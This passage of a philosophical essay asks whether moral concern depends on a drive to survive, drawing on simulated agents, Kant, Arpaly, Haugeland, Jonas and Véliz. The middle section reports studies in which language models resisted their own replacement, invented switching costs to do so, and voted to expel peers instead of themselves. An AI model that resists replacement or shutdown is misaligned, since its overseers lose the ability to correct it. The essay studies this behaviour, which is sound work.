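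If a builder makes the weight negative, say *w* = −0.5, the possessor's total drive falls by about 1.48 when the partner goes from fed to hungry, so the possessor gains reward from the partner's hunger. If it could drain the partner, it would have a motive to do so even when full. Its drive to keep itself fed is the same as before. Since that drive is equally compatible with kindness, indifference and spite, it can't be what produces the kindness.

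The agent's care for itself gives it a measure of how bad hunger is and, in the grid, the experience it needs to read a partner's expression. Reading the expression works only because the two agents are built alike. A forager that had learned what its own warning lights meant would learn nothing from them about a hedgehog. And knowing how badly off others are doesn't make the agent give weight to their condition. The 2025 argument that an embodied agent might come to maintain a reliable partner as part of itself would require the agent to acquire that weight on its own, but the researchers fixed it in all these simulations.

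The second end may still be the agent's own. If Churchland is right, natural selection did something similar to mammals, and a mother's love for her young is still her own. It is less clear whether the coupled agent's end is for its partner to be fed or just for the total drive to be low. At a weight of 0.5, a fed possessor with a hungry partner has a total drive of 1.55 if it eats and 0.37 if it passes. If it could switch off the coupling and then eat, the total would be 0.05. By that measure it would do best to leave, like the students in Batson's experiment who went home. Neither simulation offered the agent this choice.

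### Agents with nothing to lose

It is also doubtful how far the agents in Yoshida and Man preserve themselves. Suppose β is 1, and an uncoupled possessor starts out fed and eats at every step. Its drive stays at 0.05, so its reward at each step is 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, and its total is 0 whether it lives for ten steps or 2,000. Yoshida and Man describe no penalty for the end of a run, so a long life is worth no more to this agent than a short one. Even if it starved, it would lose only the 2.95 that it lost on becoming hungry.

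This matters because a starving partner ends the run for both agents. An uncoupled possessor that valued its own continuation would have an excellent instrumental reason to feed the partner. Instead it kept itself perfectly fed until the run stopped. If the researchers had taken off 10 points whenever a run ended, feeding a partner on the point of starving would have cost the possessor about 0.3 and saved it 10, and it would probably have learned to share with no coupling at all. The result that agents share only when coupled therefore holds for agents to which the end of the run means nothing. (Sanyal avoided the complication by letting the agent's run continue after the partner's death.)

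In a third environment, both agents could move around a field, gather food and feed each other. At each step, each had a 1-in-2,000 chance of an accident that left it unable to move until its partner fed it. Either might later need rescuing, so each had some self-interested reason to keep the other alive. The uncoupled agents still didn't learn to help. The reward may have given survival too little weight here too, or the benefit of rescuing a partner may have come too late and too rarely for the agents to discover it by trial and error.

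The agents regulate a reading, and eating usually keeps them going, so they have a self-preservation drive in the broad sense. They resemble the forager, whose drive tracks its charge and not its survival. An animal needn't value survival as such either, since hunger and pain often keep it alive. But an animal's death is permanent, while the simulated agent starts again after each run with everything it has learned. Yoshida and Man call an agent vulnerable if being in a bad state makes it worse at looking after itself. Of their three environments, only the field clearly makes agents vulnerable in this sense, because an agent with very little energy there can't move. These experiments haven't yet shown what an agent would do for others if it had to fear its own permanent loss.

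### Self-preservation that nobody built in

An agent might also preserve itself without a drive to do so. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) summarises Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that a capable agent with almost any goal has an instrumental reason to keep running, because the goal is easier to achieve if the agent is still running. For example, a machine whose only goal is to turn on radios has a reason to avoid being scrapped, because it couldn't turn on any more radios afterwards.

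Wanting to survive only in order to turn on radios gives a machine no reason to spare anyone, and it may give the machine a reason to harm people who try to switch it off. But unlike an agent that wants to survive for its own sake, this machine would have a reason to step aside if another were ready to take over and would turn on more radios.

Migliarini and colleagues tested language models on a choice of this kind. They wrote 1,000 cases in which someone must decide whether to replace an AI system with another that scores better on average, by up to five percentage points. Each of 23 models judged every case twice, once after being told it was the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it was in that role but replacing it when it was the proposed replacement. Thirteen models did this in more than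 40 per cent of cases. The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 Fast.

These models often invented switching costs when given the role of the old system and dismissed the same costs when given the role of the new one. This is a reason for caution about letting a model approve its own replacement. But it is weak evidence of a drive to survive, because the same model defended opposite systems depending on which role the researchers had given it. A barrister likewise favours whichever side hires her, without necessarily having a stake in the outcome. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture the models' underlying motivations.

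In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) put language models in a situation closer to the forager's. Five agents shared a simulated fishery, and each needed seven fish a round. In the harshest version, the lake could supply only 28, enough for four agents. The agents could propose laws and vote on them, including laws that expelled a member. In seven of the eight models, agents were more likely to vote for their own proposal when it would expel another agent than when it would expel them. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, supported its own proposals 85 per cent of the time when they would expel another agent and 3 per cent of the time when they would expel the proposer.

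To test what influenced the votes, Rehm gave the models a fixed law and varied a short note attached to it. With no note, agents accepted their own removal 34 per cent of the time when the lake couldn't feed everyone. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and a note telling them to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent. Support for expelling a peer fell by only 10 percentage points on average when voters were told that the peer would die, but by 28 when they were told that expulsion required evidence and a prior warning. The agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90 per cent of ballots under every version of the note, including those under which they mostly voted for expulsion.

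A person's willingness to make a sacrifice also depends on what others say about duty, so the effect of the notes doesn't prove that the models have no drive. But it is hard to identify a built-in tendency in behaviour that one sentence can almost reverse. Language models learn from human writing, in which people threatened with death or dismissal usually resist, so a model that continues such a story convincingly will produce the same words as one trying to survive. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of earlier tests, concludes that role-playing and following instructions remain possible explanations of apparent self-preservation. It adds that those tests made the threat very obvious and didn't look for subtler behaviour, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources well in advance.

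Better evidence would come from a model that tried to keep itself running whatever role people gave it, even when nobody had pointed out a threat and the effort made it worse at its task. Researchers would still have to rule out Omohundro's explanation by checking whether the model would resist being replaced by a successor that could pursue all its other goals better.

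## What would turn avoiding harm into moral concern?

Coupling led simulated agents to feed their partners, and Hobbes's arguments can give a prudent agent reason not to attack its equals. But both kinds of agent could behave this way without acting for the other's sake, which moral concern requires. Comparing agents that all do the same thing helps show what acting for another's sake adds.

Imagine a man standing on a narrow path, looking frightened. On different days, two delivery robots and a cyclist come down the path, and each stops just short of him.

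- The *self-protecting robot* stops because a collision would dent its casing.
- The *coupled robot* has a casing too strong to dent. It stops because the fear on the man's face disturbs its own regulated state.
- The *cyclist* stops because hitting the man would hurt him.

### What the cyclist has that the robots lack

Someone who watched only these three stops couldn't tell the motives apart, but they would come apart in other circumstances.

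| | Self-protecting robot | Coupled robot | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A frightened man** | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| **A frightened man, when a collision wouldn't damage the traveller** | Drives on | Stops | Stops |
| **A man asleep on the path** | Stops | Drives on | Stops |
| **A paper poster of a frightened man** | Drives on | Stops | Rides on once she sees what it is |

The self-protecting robot treats the man as it would treat a concrete bollard. The coupled robot responds to something that usually goes with harm to the man, but isn't the harm itself. A builder could improve it by making it predict distress, so that it stopped for a sleeping man who would wake up in pain. But if the man were under anaesthetic and the collision would kill him before he woke, the robot would predict no distress and drive on, even though the harm to him would be greater.

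Unlike either robot, the cyclist is trying to keep the man from getting hurt, so she has succeeded only if he is unhurt. If she saw another cyclist speeding towards him as she left, she would shout a warning. Neither robot would have any motive to do that once it was out of range. The cyclist's feelings don't need to be stronger than the coupled robot's disturbance for this difference to hold, and she may feel only mild annoyance at having to brake.

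### The honest shopkeeper

Kant discusses a similar contrast in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, even children, because honesty is good for business. Velleman compares him with a second shopkeeper who would like to shortchange his customers and refrains only because it is forbidden. For Kant, only the second man's honesty has moral worth.

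The moral worth of an act is the extent to which someone deserves praise or blame for it. Arpaly points out in *Moral Worth* that this differs from whether the act is right. Kant, for example, never denies that the prudent shopkeeper does the right thing.

The shopkeeper's desire for profit will lead him to cheat whenever cheating pays, but Arpaly doesn't think this unreliability is why he deserves no praise. Even if honesty always paid, it would still seem an accident that he did right. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* because it is scandalous. The reader has picked a very good novel, but for a reason unrelated to what makes it good.

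This limits what Hobbes and Gauthier could have achieved. Suppose a sovereign closed the gaps in their arguments by detecting every attack and punishing it severely, even an attack on a hedgehog. The forager would then have an excellent reason never to harm anyone, but that reason would still be self-interest, like the prudent shopkeeper's.

H. A. Prichard's *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912) describes someone who finds his duties tiresome and wonders whether he really has a reason to do them, or should just try to have a good time. Like Glaucon in the *Republic*, he wants a proof. If a philosopher proves to him that repaying his debts will make him happier, he may now want to repay them. But he asked whether he *ought* to, and Prichard thinks showing that a duty is advantageous doesn't answer that question.

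Prichard seems right about that. If I borrowed £50 from a friend who has forgotten about it, I owe her the money whether or not repaying it will benefit me. His account of how we know our obligations is harder to accept. He says we can only apprehend them directly, by thinking about the situation we are in, so the demand for proof is illegitimate. But people have felt certain of obligations they didn't have, so it seems reasonable to ask for some justification.

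### Responding to what makes an act right

Arpaly proposes that people deserve moral praise for doing the right thing only if they do it for the reasons that make it right. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Markovits 2010) defends a similar account, on which the reasons that move the agent must coincide with those that justify the act. This idea fits the three travellers well. Stopping is right because the man would otherwise get hurt. The cyclist stops for that reason, but the self-protecting robot stops to avoid a dent, and the coupled robot stops to avoid a disturbance in its own state.

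A Kantian might add that the cyclist must be moved by the thought that stopping is *right*. Arpaly rejects this with two examples. In one, an extremist named Ron thinks killing people isn't generally wrong, but killing Jews is. He wants to kill Tamara, and refrains only because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. Ron does the right thing from a sense of duty, but he deserves no praise, because Tamara's ethnicity isn't what makes it wrong to kill her.

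Her other example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck's society has taught him that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner, and he believes it. He decides that he ought to turn Jim in, but when he gets the chance he can't do it, and he concludes that he is weak and bad. On Arpaly's reading, Huck has spent so long talking and travelling with Jim that he has come to see him as a person like himself, though he never puts this into words. If that is why he can't betray Jim, he acts for the reason that makes his act right, even though he believes it is wrong.

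Huck is also a problem for Prichard, because Huck's false obligation seems as obvious to him as any real one. Prichard could reply that Huck hasn't considered all the relevant facts about Jim. But then Huck has good reason to doubt what he seems to apprehend directly, and an argument might help him.

Many philosophers now think that an act can have moral worth either because the agent cares about doing right or because they care about what makes the act right. Arpaly opposes this compromise in a more recent paper, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*. We can identify moral concern without settling this dispute. Huck has it for Jim, and Ron has none for Tamara. The shopkeeper who refrains from cheating only because it is forbidden may have none for his customers either, even if Kant is right to admire him. In Michael Stocker's well-known example, a friend visits you in hospital and you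 learn that he came purely out of duty. You might respect him for coming and still be disappointed.

Kant's own view of sympathy goes too far in the opposite direction. He says that when people who enjoy spreading happiness help others, their help is right and amiable but has no moral worth. He then imagines that grief has left one of these people unable to feel sympathy, and that he keeps helping from duty alone. Kant thinks this man's help now has moral worth for the first time.

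A helper who helped only for the pleasure of it would resemble the coupled robot. But Arpaly, like Butler, thinks we sometimes enjoy things that we don't do for the enjoyment. If the cheerful helper brings his neighbour soup because she is ill, and enjoys doing it, his reason is the same as the cyclist's. Arpaly thinks the grieving helper deserves more praise because he cares enough about others to help them even while grieving. Someone who gives to charity on a whim, because her credit card happens to be near the bed, also acts for a moral reason, but she doesn't care very much.

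Any account of this kind depends on what makes acts right. Markovits argues that her account creates a difficulty for utilitarians, who think an act is right if it produces the most happiness overall. The cyclist was thinking of the man in front of her, not of total happiness. If only the total made it right to stop, stopping for the man's sake would earn her no credit, which is very hard to believe. Utilitarians can answer that the man's pain is part of the total, so she is responding to part of what makes the act right.

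### Concern that began in self-interest

An agent whose good behaviour began in self-interest can still come to have moral concern. Suppose Kant's shopkeeper started out giving correct change only to attract customers, and has now known many of them for decades. In the week before he closes for good, a woman with poor eyesight hands him a £50 note, thinking it is a £20 note. He has no future trade to protect, and nobody else has seen the note. If he gives it back because she will need the money, he is acting for her sake, even though he first learned to be honest for profit.

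Steinberg's point about the origin of desires applies to him, and Arpaly makes a similar one about how long a concern has lasted. She imagines a teacher who has never cared about his students but comes to care about them deeply after reading a novel about teaching. If the change is genuine, his devotion is no shallower than that of Steve, a colleague who hasn't missed a class in 26 years. Steve's attendance is only evidence of devotion. If he would have been just as punctual managing children in a dangerous fireworks factory, his attendance is not to his credit.

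The shopkeeper may merely have kept up a habit that has outlived its purpose. We could test this in situations that the habit doesn't cover. When the same woman leaves her medicine on the counter, he will probably run after her with it if he cares about her, but he will do nothing if he has only a habit of giving correct change. Fearnley argues that anyone who accepts an account like Arpaly's or Markovits's should build in counterfactuals, that is, claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. But the account shouldn't require the agent to do well in all of those circumstances, because someone who is kind except when she is severely depressed still acts for other people's sake when she is well.

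A coupled agent could in principle change as the shopkeeper did, but it would have to keep helping its partner after the coupling was cut. Sanyal's agent stopped helping at that point.

### Conforming to a norm and being guided by one

The self-protecting robot conforms to the norm "don't run into people" as long as its casing is easy to dent. In a 2006 interview, the American philosopher John Haugeland pointed out that the moon follows a rule in a similar sense, by orbiting the earth on a certain path at a certain speed. The interview goes on to contrast this with human rule-following (Haugeland and Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*). Kant had made much the same distinction when he wrote that everything in nature works according to laws, but only rational beings can act according to their conception of a law.

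We would expect an agent guided by a norm to recognise when it has broken the norm, to follow it when doing so puts the agent at a disadvantage, and to respond to criticism. A regulated drive can produce some of this behaviour.

Moral concern helps an agent notice certain mistakes. Suppose a builder makes a robot keep 30 centimetres away from any adult-sized object, and it knocks over a toddler too short for its sensors to detect. The robot has still done everything its drive requires, because it kept its distance from everything it was supposed to avoid. If the cyclist did the same thing, she would realise that looking out for adults wasn't enough, because she was keeping her distance in order not to hurt people. Huck can recognise this kind of mistake too. He surprises himself by apologising to Jim, though nothing in the rules he grew up with required it.

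A drive can also make an agent keep to a norm even at great harm to itself. With a high enough coupling weight, an agent will go hungry to feed its partner. Arpaly treats persistence as a sign of how much someone cares. She contrasts Huck with the Nazi minister Joseph Goebbels, whose diaries record attacks of compassion for the regime's victims that he overcame fairly easily. She thinks he would have deserved hardly any praise even if he had once given in and let somebody escape. But persistence shows concern only if the agent is persisting in the right thing. A machine that drained its own battery to keep other people's radios on would be extremely persistent without caring about anyone.

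Accepting criticism is harder to explain by a drive, because it involves telling good criticism from bad. A builder could fit the robot with a red button that makes it keep further away from people whenever someone presses it. The robot would change in response to complaints, but it would change just as readily if a vandal pressed the button all night. Haugeland thought the deepest part of being human is the ability to distinguish what one is told to do from what one ought to do. Huck's neighbours would have criticised him severely for helping Jim, and he would have been right to ignore them.

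A regulated drive lets an agent detect departures from a target and pursue that target even when it must give up a great deal, but it doesn't let the agent discover that the target is wrong. For that, the agent needs some understanding of what the target was for, such as keeping people from getting hurt.

Haugeland was confident that no computer could have this capacity. He argued that people can refuse to follow a rule, whereas a computer can't refuse to run its highest-priority program. He considered the reply that someone who refuses out of conscience is only following a higher-priority rule of their own, and called it "absurd, and even vile", but he didn't explain why it was false. Refusal alone is also a weaker test than it may have seemed in 2006, since language models now regularly decline instructions and can explain what is wrong with a rule. They may do so only because of how people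 trained them, but parents and teachers train children's consciences too, and we don't usually think that this makes a conscience fake. A better question about a model or a child is whether it matters to them if someone gets hurt.

### Whether caring requires something to lose

In an earlier essay, Haugeland said that the trouble with computers is that they "don't give a damn". *The Prospects for AI*, Lancaster University's course notes on this essay, repeats his story of a friend who kept a tame white rat. A dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly lowered her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded.

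To translate this story into German, a translator has to decide whether "sheepishly" means in a simple, stupid or bashful way. Haugeland thought that the translator could choose correctly only by appreciating how embarrassing the incident was. He thought this required the translator to have a self that mattered to them and that embarrassment, shame or guilt could damage.

As a claim about translation, this now looks wrong. Language models routinely translate stories like this one, though few people think the models have ever been embarrassed. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) defends the idea that genuine understanding requires care and the capacity to take responsibility, and applies it to language models. If that idea is right, a good translation isn't enough to show genuine understanding.

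Haugeland's remark seems more plausible as a claim about morality, because someone who can't feel guilty about hurting people seems to be missing something important. But a self-preservation drive doesn't protect the self that guilt can damage. The forager guards its battery carefully and can't feel guilt. A person may also risk her life to avoid a shameful act, as Aristotle thought a brave soldier would.

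Hans Jonas tied caring much more closely to survival. According to Manchester Jewish Studies' *Darwin's Jews*, he began in the 1950s to look to biology for a basis for ethics that didn't depend on God. His teacher Martin Heidegger had made "care" central to human existence. In a passage quoted in *Hans Jonas' Philosophy of the Organism* (2013), Jonas complained that Heidegger never traced care back to the body and its need for food. He returned to the subject in a 1991 lecture, *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality*, which also appeared in Portuguese as *O fardo e a benção da mortalidade* (Jonas, 2009).

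1. A stone continues to exist without doing anything, but an organism has to keep taking in matter and using it, so it can fail at any time.
2. Because it can fail, some things help it to continue and others threaten it.
3. So things first came to matter to something when life began.
4. So nothing could matter to a being that was unable to fail.

Weber and Varela built on the first three lines, and line 3 has the difficulties already raised about bacteria. But even if we grant line 3, line 4 doesn't follow. People first developed writing largely to keep accounts, but later used it for other things, such as poetry. Similarly, value might have begun with need without being limited to creatures in need.

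Ayn Rand, a novelist who defended egoism, reached line 4 in fewer steps in a 1961 lecture. She asked her audience to imagine an immortal robot that nothing could damage or change. She argued that it couldn't have any values because it would have nothing to gain or lose. But a robot that nothing can affect also can't notice a drowning child, let alone feel sorry for one, and it may lack values for that reason rather than because it can't be harmed.

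In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas himself bases responsibility on the other's vulnerability and the agent's power to help, rather than on the agent's own mortality or anything else it stands to lose. His main example is a newborn baby. Adults are responsible for the baby because it will die without care and they are able to provide it.

### Véliz on feeling

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that a moral agent must be sentient, meaning able to feel at least pleasure and pain. A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly as we do, gives to charity and apologises for its mistakes, but feels nothing. Véliz thinks that it couldn't be a moral agent, and that existing algorithms resemble it in this respect.

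1. To act for a moral reason, such as that an act will hurt someone, an agent must understand what it is to hurt someone.
2. Only a being that has felt something like pain can understand this.
3. Moral zombies and algorithms have never felt anything.
4. So they can't act for moral reasons, and aren't moral agents.

Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps off. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to the reason she gave, since it has no idea what pain feels like.

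Line 2 is the most open to dispute. The people born unable to feel pain who still minded other people's injuries don't refute it, because they had suffered in other ways, and Véliz accepts that we needn't have felt every kind of pain. But there may be more than one way to understand that something is bad for somebody. An electrician who can't see red can still learn which wire is red and avoid it because touching it would be dangerous. The zombie might likewise learn that pressure on a foot is bad for the foot's owner, and step off for that reason.

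Véliz would answer that the zombie still wouldn't care. In her view, values are only items on a list for a being that doesn't feel, perhaps each with a number for its importance. She appeals to Hume's view that beliefs can't move us to act without some passion. But this helps her only if a passion has to be felt, and Smithies and Weiss disagree about that with philosophers who think a desire is a disposition to act. If Smithies and Weiss are right, the zombie has no basic desires and Véliz has a strong case. Otherwise, a being without feelings could want the woman's foot to be safe.

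She also worries that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, we will let the people who build and use them escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful about what we say in court, but it doesn't show whether algorithms can be moral agents. When an employee commits fraud on her manager's orders, both are moral agents, and blaming the employee doesn't excuse the manager.

Véliz's argument doesn't support the idea that a moral agent needs a drive to survive. She considers the suggestion that advanced machines will develop drives such as self-protection, and that moral motivation is only a small step from there. She replies that "drive" is a misleading word for a goal that involves no feeling. By her standard, the forager is no closer to being a moral agent than a machine that doesn't protect itself at all. Sentience isn't sufficient either. Véliz suggests that psychopaths, who can feel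 pain and pleasure, fall short of full moral agency because they lack emotions such as guilt and compassion.

### A benevolent being that nothing can harm

Imagine a being, the guardian, that has always existed, never needs food or rest, and cannot be injured or destroyed. Since nothing has ever threatened it, it has no drive to preserve itself. But it can feel. It enjoys watching otters play and is sorry when it sees an animal in pain. One evening it finds a hedgehog caught in a wire fence and spends an hour working it free, because the hedgehog is suffering.

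The guardian seems to have moral concern as clearly as anyone does. It would pass the tests that separated the cyclist from the robots, since it would help an unconscious hedgehog and ignore a realistic toy. Many religious people have believed in a God who can't be harmed and loves his creatures, and even people who reject this belief don't usually think it contradictory.

The guardian cares about the hedgehog even though its own life and health are not at stake. It will be sad if the hedgehog dies, so in one sense it does have something to lose, but only because it already cares. If others' welfare counts as something to lose, then every being that cares about others has something to lose, whether or not it has a self-preservation drive.

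Jonas could reply that there couldn't be such a being, because only creatures that have to keep themselves alive can feel. He may be right. Every creature we know to have feelings has a body that can fail, and Man and Damasio suggested that a machine might need something similar to acquire feelings. An imaginary case doesn't show that anyone could build a guardian. But how feelings come about is a different question from what caring consists in. Suppose a woman who has loved her daughter for ten years drinks a potion that makes her indestructible. She may have needed a vulnerable body to become capable of love, but we wouldn't expect the potion to end her love for her daughter.

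Concern for others and the will to survive can each exist without the other in real people too. A man of ninety may be ready to die and still lie awake worrying about his grandson's operation, while a hired killer may fight desperately for his own life and not care about anyone else's.

An agent can also have feelings without valuing others' welfare. The guardian could have an equally indestructible twin that loves music and finds the hedgehog's squeals irritating. The twin would leave the hedgehog in the wire and go somewhere quieter. If it became mortal, it would have a reason to avoid sharp wire, but it might care no more about the hedgehog than before.
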